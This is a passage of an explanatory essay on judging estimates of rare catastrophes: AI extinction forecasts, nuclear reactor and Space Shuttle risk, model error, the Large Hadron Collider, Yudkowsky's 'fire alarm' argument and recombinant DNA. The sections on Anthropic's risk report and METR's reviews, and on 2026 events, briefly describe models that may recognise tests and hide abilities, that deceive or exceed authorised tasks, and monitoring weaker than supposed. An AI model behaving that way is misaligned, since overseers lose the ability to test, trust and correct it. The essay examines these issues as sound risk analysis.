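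That supports the specialists' view of how fast AI is progressing, but it does not show that they were right about extinction, which also depends on whether people can control the systems they build. The institute found no clear link between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk, so we cannot use the scores to tell which group to trust.

### Can anyone score a forecast of a rare event?

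In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasters' past success cannot justify trust in their estimates of the risk of extinction by AI, because scoring rules barely register exaggerated forecasts of rare events. An insurer can justify a probability with past accidents, and an astronomer can combine counts of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate the chance of a large one. Forecasters of extinction by AI have neither a reference class nor a tested theory, so they have to ask for trust based on their past success.

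They imagine two forecasters who answer questions about events whose true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always gives the true chance. The other does too, except that this forecaster never goes below 1%. The two differ on only one question in a hundred, and on those the average loss from the exaggeration is also about one hundredth of a point on the logarithmic scoring rule. Over all the questions, the average difference is therefore around

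0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

Luck changes the average score over *N* questions by about √(0.1/*N*), so detecting the difference takes on the order of 100 million questions. With the Brier score, another common scoring rule, it takes about a trillion.

The number of forecasts needed depends heavily on the set-up. Narayanan and Kapoor give the two forecasters different questions, so good luck on one set can hide the better forecaster's advantage. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and about 100,000 forecasts are enough. If the organisers ask only about events with a true chance below 1%, about 1,100 are enough. The forecaster who never goes below 1% would then expect 11 of the events to happen, when only five or six should. By the rule of three, 300 events without a single occurrence would be enough to show that a forecaster is wrong to give 1% to events that really have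 a one-in-a-million chance.

Researchers can therefore measure skill on rare events when there are many of them and the answers come quickly, as with equipment failures. But nobody can assemble even 300 independent questions that resemble extinction by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion still holds, but more because of the missing reference class than because of the hundred million forecasts.

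They also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to study it or to take up forecasting. The logarithmic rule also imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero to an event that then happens, which encourages unsure forecasters to give higher probabilities. titotal adds that people often think they are being humble when they choose a moderate number. Someone who knows nothing about volcanoes might give 5% for a supereruption at Yellowstone within 50 years, about 700 times the scientific estimate. These are reasons to suspect a bias, but they don't show how large it is. The pace of AI progress is the only part of the problem on which forecasts have been scored, and the tournament's participants underestimated it.

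A product manager at Metaculus, a forecasting website, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that people who avoid numbers are still making forecasts. Calling a risk "negligible" is a forecast, but readers interpret the word very differently. Numbers also show how people respond to evidence. Suppose one person puts extinction by AI at one in a million and another at 10%. If an AI-enabled cyberattack then shut down the American power grid for a day, the first might move to one in a thousand, while the second, who had expected something of the kind, might move only to 10.2%. These changes would reveal how each person had thought the world worked, and the attack would be evidence against the first person's view.

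The same reply cites Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. On Metaculus, the combined forecast of an invasion before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February, while several commentators were still predicting that it would not happen. But the question concerned the near future, and troops were visibly gathering at the border, so the example doesn't show that the same people can estimate the chance of extinction by 2100. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works in geopolitics, and they support forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects.

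The argument about avoiding numbers is harder to answer. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves believe that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which means comparing two probabilities that nobody can check against outcomes. They place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom, but that concerns whether restrictions are legitimate and does not make either probability easier to estimate.

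The regulator's question about the cascade is much closer to the kind that experts can answer well, because grid operators have records of faults that spread and of many more that did not, and an analyst can turn these into seed questions. No comparable records exist for extinction by AI. The estimates of 3% and 0.38% are good evidence of what two groups believed in 2022, but the gap between them shows how little the available facts constrained either group.

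## Checking the estimate and allowing for its errors

The regulator's event tree gives one path to a blackout a probability of 5 in 100,000 per utility-year, and there has been no blackout to check that figure against. Nuclear engineers were in the same position when they first calculated the chance of a meltdown. The world's reactors have since run for more than 15,000 reactor-years and several cores have melted, so we can now compare such calculations with what happened.

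### Calculated and observed reactor accidents

Siu and colleagues collected recent assessments of 61 American reactors. The owners had prepared most of these assessments to support requests for changes to their licences. The calculated core damage frequencies ranged from about 4 in a million to 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and averaged about 5 in 100,000. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, several researchers instead divided the number of past accidents by the reactor-years of operation. Their estimates ranged from about 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 1,000 per reactor-year.

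That range is wide partly because the researchers counted different reactors. The highest figure, from Thomas Cochran, covers only boiling-water reactors with the older containment designs used at Fukushima. Those reactors had three accidents in 1,900 reactor-years. For all power reactors, Cochran first got 8 in 10,000. A year later, he dropped some doubtful cases and got 4 in 10,000.

Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, used the same record against the companies that sell reactors. Vendors had offered India three new designs with calculated core damage frequencies between 1 and 7 in 10 million, at least 70 times lower than the American average. Raju counted eight core damage accidents in 15,247 reactor-years up to the end of 2012. He started from the uniform prior and asked how probable it was that the true rate was as low as a vendor's figure. For *n* accidents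 in *T* reactor-years and a very small rate *r*, the answer is approximately

(*rT*)^(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 1)!

where the exclamation mark means multiplying together all the whole numbers up to that one. For the French EPR, *rT* is about 0.011, and the formula gives 0.011^9/9!, or roughly 5 × 10^−24. Raju warns against taking such numbers literally, but they leave a lot of room for error.

To allow for reactors having become safer, Raju let the accident rate fall steadily over the industry's history, by a factor of up to 50. The probability for the EPR was still only 3 × 10^−16, but this result depends heavily on the limit of 50. If safety improved by the full factor of 50, the present rate that best fits eight accidents is about 4 in 100,000, which is close to the American average but still some 60 times the EPR's figure. Raju's model leaves almost no room for a design hundreds of times safer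 than its predecessors, however good the engineering. A vendor can fairly object to that assumption, but would then have to prove the improvement from the design itself, because the new reactors have run for far too short a time to demonstrate it.

Siu and colleagues defend the American calculations by arguing that a world average treats all reactors as interchangeable, when they differ in design, location and regulation. Even among American boiling-water reactors, the highest calculated core damage frequency is about 20 times the lowest. Plants also change over time. Assessments from the mid-1990s imply about one core damage accident a century for a fleet of 100 reactors, and recent ones imply one every 200 years. Some of that decrease came from safer plants and some from better modelling.

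The American record alone is too short to show whether the calculated average is right. One accident, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years gives a rate of about 3 in 10,000 per reactor-year, but the 90% range runs from 1 in 100,000 to 8 in 10,000, which includes the calculated average. If the true rate had been 5 in 100,000 throughout, the chance of at least one accident by now would have been about one in six.

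### One accident or three

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three of its reactors melted down. According to Raju, the water disabled 12 of the 13 backup diesel generators. If each generator had an independent one-in-ten chance of failing in a given year, 12 of the 13 would fail in the same year about once in 100 billion years. But this was a common-cause failure, in which one flood affected several reactors as well as several generators.

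Raju counts Fukushima as three accidents because all three reactors contribute to the operating time he divides by. This is correct for the average number of damaged cores per reactor-year. But his formula also assumes that accidents are independent, and one tsunami caused all three, so counting them separately overstates the evidence. He repeats the calculation with Fukushima as a single accident, and the vendors' figures still fail by an enormous margin.

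Researchers also disagree about which earlier events to include. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database*, count only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the three reactors at Fukushima. They treat Raju's other three cases as precursors because each damaged less than 1% of the core. At Saint-Laurent in France in 1969, for instance, 50 kilograms of the reactor's more than 100 tonnes of fuel melted.

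These choices barely affect the case against the vendors, but they matter a lot for the American average. The last column below gives the chance of at least that many accidents in 15,247 reactor-years if the true rate were 5 in 100,000 and accidents were independent.

| Accidents included | Number | Accidents per 10,000 reactor-years | Chance at the American average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raju's list, Fukushima as three | 8 | 5.2 | 1 in 700,000 |
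| Raju's list, Fukushima as one | 6 | 3.9 | 1 in 7,000 |
| Wheatley's list, Fukushima as three | 5 | 3.3 | 1 in 900 |
| Wheatley's list, Fukushima as one | 3 | 2.0 | 1 in 24 |

With the most lenient count, bad luck could almost explain the mismatch. With any of the others it could not, but those counts rule out only the idea that reactors everywhere, including Chernobyl, were as safe over 50 years as today's American plants are supposed to be, which no American owner has to defend. Raju has not shown that 5 in 100,000 is too low for the plants it describes, but he has shown that experience does not support the vendors' figures and that anyone who relies on them is trusting the model alone.

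If the regulator is right that every plant is different and keeps changing, no accident record will ever be long enough to test a plant's risk assessment. Siu and colleagues accept that a large gap between statistics and calculations should at least make analysts re-examine their models.

Precursors offer a more direct test because there are more of them. Wheatley and colleagues cite a finding that 30% of the notable American precursors between 2000 and 2010 were missing from the plants' own assessments. The assessments were more accurate about individual components, and the NRC found that the failure rates they used broadly agreed with those seen in operation. The more serious weakness is therefore that the list of paths to an accident is incomplete. Published error ranges seldom account for this, because they usually reflect only uncertainty about the inputs. They also leave out sabotage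 and ageing.

An accident count can also depend on a single piece of luck. The same tsunami flooded Fukushima Daini, a four-reactor plant about ten kilometres down the coast. One outside power line survived, and it gave the staff the information and control they used to prevent a meltdown.

### The Space Shuttle

A short record can settle a disagreement if the estimates are far enough apart. In January 1986 the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up soon after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the vehicle and crew. Their answers, which he described in an appendix to the commission's report, ranged from roughly 1 in 100, mostly from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. He pointed out that if the managers were right,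 NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

NASA flew the Space Shuttle 135 times before retiring it in 2011, and lost two orbiters, *Challenger* and then *Columbia* in 2003. If the chance of a loss was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of at least two losses in 135 flights was about 39%. If it was 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of at least two losses was about one in a million. This comparison doesn't require deciding which accidents to count.

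Much of the appendix examines the source of the managers' confidence. A safety official had studied nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type used for the Shuttle's boosters, and found that 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. In one document, NASA avoided this reference class by arguing that a vehicle carrying people must have a chance of success very close to 1. Feynman could not tell whether this meant the chance was close to 1 or ought to be.

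NASA's argument about the rubber seals in the boosters' joints is a clearer case of bad reasoning. One of these seals failed in a *Challenger* booster. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a seal a third of a radius deep. In a test, a seal had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so NASA claimed a safety factor of three. But the designers had not intended the seals to erode at all. The erosion meant something was happening that nobody understood, and surviving it once was no assurance that the next flight would be safe.

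The engineers' figure of 1 in 100 matches the final count well, but this does not prove that they understood the risk. When NASA reassessed the whole programme around the time of its last flight, it put the risk at about 1 in 10 for the early missions and 1 in 90 for the final ones. If that is right, the engineers' figure was far too optimistic when Feynman collected it, and the programme was somewhat lucky to lose only two shuttles.

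### The chance that the argument is wrong

*Model error* is the possibility that the assessment itself is wrong, through a missing path, a false assumption or a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg showed how to allow for it in *Probing the Improbable*, a 2010 paper about risks with very low probabilities and very high stakes. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument behind the assessment is sound. Then

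P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where the vertical bar means "given". A safety study normally reports only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its own reasoning is correct. When that number is very small, the second half of the formula can be much larger than the first.

Suppose a study puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, one such study in 1,000 contains a serious flaw, and the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000 when the study is flawed. The flaw contributes

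0.001 × 0.0001 = 10^−7

or one in 10 million, which is 100 times the published figure. More work within the same study will not help much. If the authors refined their result from one in a billion to one in a trillion, the total would fall by only about 1%.

An argument can fail because its theory is false, its model leaves out something important, or its calculation contains a mistake. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons, and it yielded 15. Their theory of nuclear reactions and their arithmetic were sound, but their model left out a reaction because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing to the explosion.

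P(X | not A) is the hardest number to estimate. A bad argument for safety is not evidence of danger, so a faulty proof that a new toaster won't destroy the world doesn't make the toaster less safe. The assessor has to ask what estimate would have been reasonable without the study, and for many activities it is still very low. The formula therefore matters most when there was already some reason to worry, or when the activity is so unfamiliar that nobody has a good alternative estimate.

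### The collider that did not destroy the Earth

Ord and his co-authors used the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, as their main example. It makes particles collide at higher energies than any earlier accelerator. Before it started in 2008, some people feared that it might create microscopic black holes that would swallow the Earth, or "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more strangelets.

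CERN's physicists did not need to work out the chance of each of these. Cosmic rays, which are particles from space, have hit the Earth's atmosphere for billions of years, often with more energy than the collider can reach. A CERN safety group calculated in 2008 that cosmic rays had already caused as many such collisions on the Earth as about 100,000 of the collider's full experimental programmes would, and far more on other bodies. If these collisions readily produced something that destroys planets, the planets and stars we see would not have lasted.

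This reasoning has a gap. A cosmic ray strikes a particle that is almost at rest, so whatever the collision creates keeps moving at nearly the speed of light and might pass straight through the Earth. In the collider, two beams meet head-on, and some of the products could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to trap them. Cosmic rays might therefore create a dangerous object without doing any harm, even if the same kind of object would be lethal when made at CERN.

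Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano dealt with this objection for black holes in 2008. The Earth would have stopped any electrically charged black holes that cosmic rays made, and white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are far denser, would have stopped neutral ones. Any black hole that could consume the Earth before the Sun dies would have destroyed those stars before they reached the great ages that astronomers observe. Standard theory also predicts that microscopic black holes would evaporate almost at once, and that the collider lacks the energy to make any unless space has extra dimensions.

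The black holes could be dangerous only if both the theory of evaporation and the argument from the stars were wrong. That is much stronger protection than a single argument that yields a very small probability, provided that the two do not share a false premise. Ord and his co-authors argued that confidence in the collider's safety could not exceed confidence in the arguments for it; they did not conclude that the collider was dangerous. Work such as answering the objection about slow particles raises that confidence. The argument from the stars also covers some dangers that nobody has thought of, because it relies on the stars' survival rather than on a list of mechanisms, but assessors of AI have no comparable natural experiment.

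### Allowing for error in the utilities' estimate

The regulator in the running example thinks there is a 5% chance that its event tree misses something important. If so, it estimates that the true rate is 1 in 1,000 per utility-year. With the checks sharing an AI model, the formula gives

0.95 × 0.00005 + 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.0000975

or about 1 in 10,000. The allowance roughly doubles the original figure of 5 in 100,000, and the fleet would now expect a blackout every 50 years or so instead of every 100.

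More than half of the new total comes from the two numbers the regulator is least sure of. If the chance of a serious omission were 1%, the total would be 6 in 100,000, and if it were 20%, the total would be 24 in 100,000. The precursors missing from American reactor assessments give some idea of what chance is reasonable. The 30% figure can't directly replace the 5%, because a missing path may add little to a plant's total risk. But reactor analysts had been improving their trees for decades, and anyone who claims to have done much better with AI agents at the first attempt should have to explain how.

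Allowing for errors in the tree also changes the estimated value of a precaution. Running the two checks on different AI models cuts the tree's estimate by 80%, but if the chance and size of an omission stay the same, the corrected estimate falls by only 39%, from about 10 to about 6 in 100,000. A precaution that would also help against unforeseen failures, such as a tested way to restore power without the agents, may therefore be worth more than the tree's estimate implies.

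The regulator can't tell from the utilities' record whether it has made the right correction. The twelve precursors implied a rate of 2.2 in 10,000. At that rate, the chance of a clean record over 400 utility-years is 92%, and at 1 in 10,000 it is 96%. The two rates mostly concern different paths, ordinary mistakes by agents in one case and unauthorised changes in the other, so both could be right. If they were added together, the chance of a clean record would still be 88%. Even at the pessimistic rate of 1 in 1,000, the first two years would pass without a blackout two times in three. The regulator would need about 25,000 utility-years without a blackout, or 125 years for this fleet, to favour the lower rate over the higher one by 20 to 1.

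### An outside review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers of advanced AI have begun to publish their own risk assessments, often giving the result in words instead of a number. In August 2026 Anthropic gave a rating of "low" to the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Its February rating was "very low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The August assessment covers the company's models up to 15 July.

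Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports this rating with a chain of eight claims. It claims, among other things, that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities they could use covertly, that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the possible harm. It also claims that the company has considered enough of the ways harm could happen, the same question of completeness that troubled the reactor analysts.

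The structure resembles an event tree without numbers, and is similarly weak when its branches depend on each other. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that did so could hide its abilities and also behave well because it recognised the test, which would undermine the evidence for two of the claims at once.

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and judged its evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that its methods would have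 detected a higher risk. Based partly on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

A reviewer can consistently accept a conclusion and reject much of the argument for it. If a model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the risk is low whether or not its developer can read its intentions. But this reason stops applying as models become more capable. A year earlier, METR had already given limited capability as part of its reason for agreeing with Anthropic about the much weaker Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). Reviewing a later model in March, METR (2026) doubted whether the alignment tests were sensitive enough, because the model might notice it was being tested. If limited capability alone can no longer support the rating, Anthropic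 will need better evidence of the kind the reviewers found inadequate. One way to get it is to train a model with a hidden fault and see whether assessors who do not know about the fault can find it.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the October review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

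METR had greater access in November, when it used extensive private data to examine the danger that AI will speed up AI research itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's threshold for early warning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but it means readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence that METR itself found open to several interpretations.

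### Signs of a weak assessment

A reader can often recognise a weak assessment without repeating the calculation. Each of the following signs is a reason to ask for more evidence, though none proves that the answer is wrong.

- The result is more precise than the method allows. The vendor of one reactor design gave its core damage frequency as 5.09 × 10^−7, although Siu and colleagues put the uncertainty in such results at orders of magnitude.
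- The published range covers uncertain inputs only, and nobody has estimated the chance that a path is missing.
- The people who work on the system give much higher figures than the people who approve it. The assessor should collect both sets privately, as in an expert elicitation.
- The authors treat an unexplained fault that did no harm as proof of a safety margin.
- Nobody can name a test result that would have raised the estimate, or show that the tests find faults planted on purpose.
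- The verdict has no expiry date, even though it depends on the abilities of a system that its developer keeps improving.
- The organization will not rely on the figure when its own money is at stake. Raju makes this charge against reactor suppliers that seek protection from liability for accidents they describe as almost impossible. It is suggestive at best, because a company may sincerely believe that an accident is very unlikely and still refuse a liability that would bankrupt it.

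## Deciding when to act if no alarm will sound

The regulator's corrected estimate for one path to a blackout is about 1 in 10,000 per utility-year, and more than half of it comes from two uncertain judgements. The utilities might reasonably ask to wait for firmer evidence, such as a serious near miss, before paying for precautions. Waiting makes sense if a clear warning will come early enough to act on. In October 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that people should expect no such warning about advanced AI.

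### Yudkowsky's argument

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly any intellectual task as well as a person can. The essay's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A fire alarm works mainly by making it socially safe to react. It is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, because most alarms are false. But everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.
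2. Experts often misjudge how near a technology is, even when they are the ones who go on to build it.
3. Nothing short of AGI itself will be a sign of its approach that everyone accepts.
4. People who wait for an agreed sign will therefore wait too long.

Yudkowsky uses chess to show how people can explain a sign away. Some people thought a computer would need something close to general intelligence to beat the world champion. When IBM's Deep Blue did it in 1997, observers learned mostly that chess was easier than they had supposed. He also reports that leading researchers said they would be persuaded AGI was near only if they saw how to build it with their present tools, stopped finding their work difficult, or were impressed by a machine's general intelligence. He expects all of these to come too late.

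The conclusion also requires that some useful work can be done now, and that this work would take too long if it began only after a disputed sign appeared. Yudkowsky points to published lists of research problems that people could already work on. He adds that anyone with a real plan to start later should be able to say what they will start and when. Some precautions take much longer than others. A utility can restrict its agents' permissions in an afternoon, but it may need a year or more to train engineers to restore a region's power without the agents. Delaying the training is therefore much riskier than delaying the restrictions.

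### The smoke-filled room

The essay's psychology comes from an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They let white smoke through a vent into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire, and recorded whether anyone reported it.

| Who was in the room | Outcome |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 18 of 24 students reported the smoke (75%) |
| Three students, none of them in on the experiment | Someone reported it in 3 of 8 groups (38%) |
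| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 1 of 10 students reported it (10%) |

If each student in a group of three had behaved as students did alone, the chance of at least one report would have been 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. The samples were small. One report from ten students is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate from 0.3% to 45%, but even 45% is well below the 75% rate for students who were alone.

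Later research supports the general finding, but with a smaller effect. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 people. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, which is modest. The reduction was smaller when the situation seemed dangerous, and when the other bystanders were ordinary participants instead of actors told to do nothing. In an experiment described in *The Psychologist*, a man became violent towards a woman. When he was small, 50% of participants went to help if they were alone and 6% if they had company. When he was large and plainly dangerous, the figures were 44% and 40%. In CCTV footage of public violence from three countries, bystanders intervened in nine incidents out of ten, according to *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd*. That doesn't rule out an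 effect on each individual, because a crowd contains many people who might step in.

These results limit the comparison with AI but don't rule it out. The presence of others seems to matter most when people are unsure whether there is any danger, and Yudkowsky expects that kind of uncertainty about AI to last.

Most of this research concerns helping a stranger, but Kinateder and Warren (2016), in *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, tested whether people leave when a fire alarm sounds. The alarm went off while 150 participants worked on an unrelated task, half of them in a laboratory and half in a virtual copy of it. Of the 50 who were alone, 26 walked to the exit. Of the 50 whose companion left, 38 walked out too, but of the 50 whose companion ignored the alarm, only nine did. An alarm that everyone could hear didn't free most people from the influence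 of one calm companion. This counts against Yudkowsky's account of how alarms work, though it supports his view that people take their cue from one another. It also shows that one person who leaves can help others to follow.

### Wright, Fermi and the missing counterexamples

Yudkowsky's best historical example is Wilbur Wright. In 1908, Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901, after a disappointing season of glider tests, that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in December 1903.

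The example of Enrico Fermi shows an expert underestimating a technology, but it also shows people acting on a disputed possibility years before anyone had proved it. According to the essay, Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he ran the first one. The physicist Leo Szilard remembered Fermi calling the chain reaction a remote possibility and, when asked what he meant, saying ten per cent. Isidor Rabi, another physicist, replied that ten per cent was not remote if it meant they might die of it. Szilard was already urging physicists to keep their results secret, and that August he got Albert Einstein to sign a warning to President Roosevelt.

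In both examples, the experts were too pessimistic about when a technology would arrive. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon erred the other way in 1965, when he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. A fair test of experts' record would need a list of forecasts chosen without regard to how they turned out. The examples justify distrust of anyone who is sure a technology is far off, but they don't show that technologies usually arrive sooner than experts expect.

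The essay's better evidence is a survey of 352 AI researchers. Some were asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave a 50% chance within 44 years. Others were asked when machines could fully take over every occupation, and they gave a 50% chance within 121 years. The second group had first been asked when several particular jobs would be automated, which may have pushed their final answer later. Even so, a gap of 77 years between two similar questions suggests that few respondents had a settled forecast. Yudkowsky also asked a conference panel to name the least impressive thing that AI would certainly not do within two years. After a silence he got two answers. One was a score of 80% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. That forecast was right by only months, as AI systems passed the mark in 2019.

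### Acting without an alarm

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, who led that survey, replied in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021). She agrees that fear of embarrassment makes people less cautious, but denies that they are waiting for an alarm or need one. In her account, concern usually grows in steps. For example, someone asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, a second person says yes, and a third goes to look. Each step makes the next less awkward, and the process can stop if the worry proves groundless.

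Her examples include climate change, the ozone layer and recombinant DNA. The ozone case supports her only in part, because gradual concern produced the first restrictions but much stronger ones came after something close to an alarm. The United States restricted ozone-destroying spray cans in the 1970s based on a theory and early measurements. Governments did not agree on the Montreal Protocol, the main treaty, until 1987, two years after scientists reported a startling hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

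Grace also doubts that fear of looking frightened explains the smoke experiment. In an earlier study by Darley and Latané, participants heard someone having a seizure in another room. They were slower to help if they believed others could hear it too, even though those others could not see how they reacted. Participants in the smoke study mostly said they had decided it was not a fire. They may have been hiding their fear, even from themselves, but they may also have taken the calm of two other people as evidence that there was no fire. In that case, a group that stays seated could be reasoning sensibly from poor evidence. Grace points out that the groups in the experiments were not in real danger, so the results cannot show how groups behave when they are.

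The two explanations call for different remedies. If people privately believe there is a danger but are afraid to say so, an anonymous survey would help. If they have concluded from their colleagues' behaviour that nothing is wrong, a survey would only confirm the mistake, and someone has to produce independent evidence.

### Why the argument cannot stand alone

No agreed alarm would precede an alien invasion or any other imaginable disaster that has never happened. If the lack of an alarm were enough reason to act, we would have to prepare for all of them.

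Bayes' rule shows what is wrong. Evidence changes the odds of a hypothesis by the ratio

P(evidence | danger is real) / P(evidence | danger is not real)

If no alarm would sound whether or not a catastrophe is coming, silence is certain either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. We therefore can't infer from Yudkowsky's premises how likely a catastrophe is. They only remove one reason for delay, the hope that the matter will soon become obvious. The case for acting still has to rest on the scenarios and estimates, together with the cost of the precaution and the time it takes. Grace similarly advises that someone who thought it right to do nothing about AGI should not change their mind merely on learning that there will be no alarm, but should check whether embarrassment has distorted their reading of the evidence.

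Yudkowsky could answer that he was addressing people who already accepted that AGI would probably come and be dangerous, and who disagreed only about when to start work. The argument is strong for those readers, but much weaker against someone who denies the danger or thinks policy should rest on documented harm.

### Recombinant DNA, 1971–1982

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, to DNA that could carry it into bacteria. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, phoned him to object that the bacteria, *E. coli*, live in the human gut. Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 other researchers had a simple way to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, and scientists at a conference that summer asked the US National Academy of Sciences to study the danger.

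In July 1974, although nobody had fallen ill, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied.

About 150 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar in California. Some, including James Watson, who had signed the letter, opposed any rules. The meeting agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the estimated risk, including the use of weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned this into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment and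 banned some experiments.

Researchers then tested whether the fear was justified. In one set of experiments, they put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into laboratory *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The NIH began to relax its guidelines at the end of 1978, and by about 1982 most experiments needed only ordinary precautions.

The episode is good evidence for Grace's view. A few worried people gradually persuaded their colleagues, despite opposition, and the field acted before any accident. But with the 1974 letter, Berg and his colleagues also created a signal that did what Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm does. Researchers in each laboratory knew that those in other laboratories had read the letter, and a young researcher could postpone an experiment without seeming timid because eleven leading scientists had asked for the delay.

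They also acted on specific dangers rather than on anything they could imagine. The letter described how particular experiments could do harm and called for a meeting to review the pause. The precaution therefore disrupted little research and could be lifted if the evidence supported that. Watson later regarded the whole affair as a mistake, and the feared bacteria do seem to have been much less dangerous than people thought. But nobody knew that in 1974, and pausing a few kinds of experiment for about seven months was a small sacrifice for time to find out.

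AI developers would find it harder to do the same. The biologists belonged to a small profession, depended heavily on public money and had little commercial revenue at stake. They could also say exactly which experiments to stop. A company that pauses AI development may lose customers to a rival that does not, and the abilities that make a model useful often make it dangerous too.

### What happened in 2026

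Three events in 2026 allow a partial test of both views. In April, Anthropic released its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organizations so that they could use it to secure their software, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, examined the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them. Also in June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

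In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model showed more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

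Also in September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to the danger surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, but considered current models low-risk.

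The two companies' decisions weaken the claim that people will do nothing without an agreed sign. Both companies held back a valuable product before any catastrophe because of what they had measured. Neither had to know when AGI would arrive, because a company can test directly for hacking skill or deception. Yudkowsky's essay is mostly about judging how far away AGI is, so its pessimism about agreed signs applies less to particular dangerous abilities.

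The disagreement over Mythos still supports the premise about signs, because specialists differed over how much had changed even with a model that people could examine. The two cases also do not show how often companies act on such evidence, since outsiders are much less likely to hear about a worrying test result that did not delay a release.

Coxon's resignation supports the premise about social safety, because it drew more attention to the danger than many technical reports had, even though it measured nothing. It fits Grace's account equally well, because one person went first and made the subject easier for others to raise. But people who notice the danger can still disagree about how to respond. Hubinger's two judgements are consistent with each other, yet one reader could take them as a reason to stop building more capable models and another as a reason to carry on for now.

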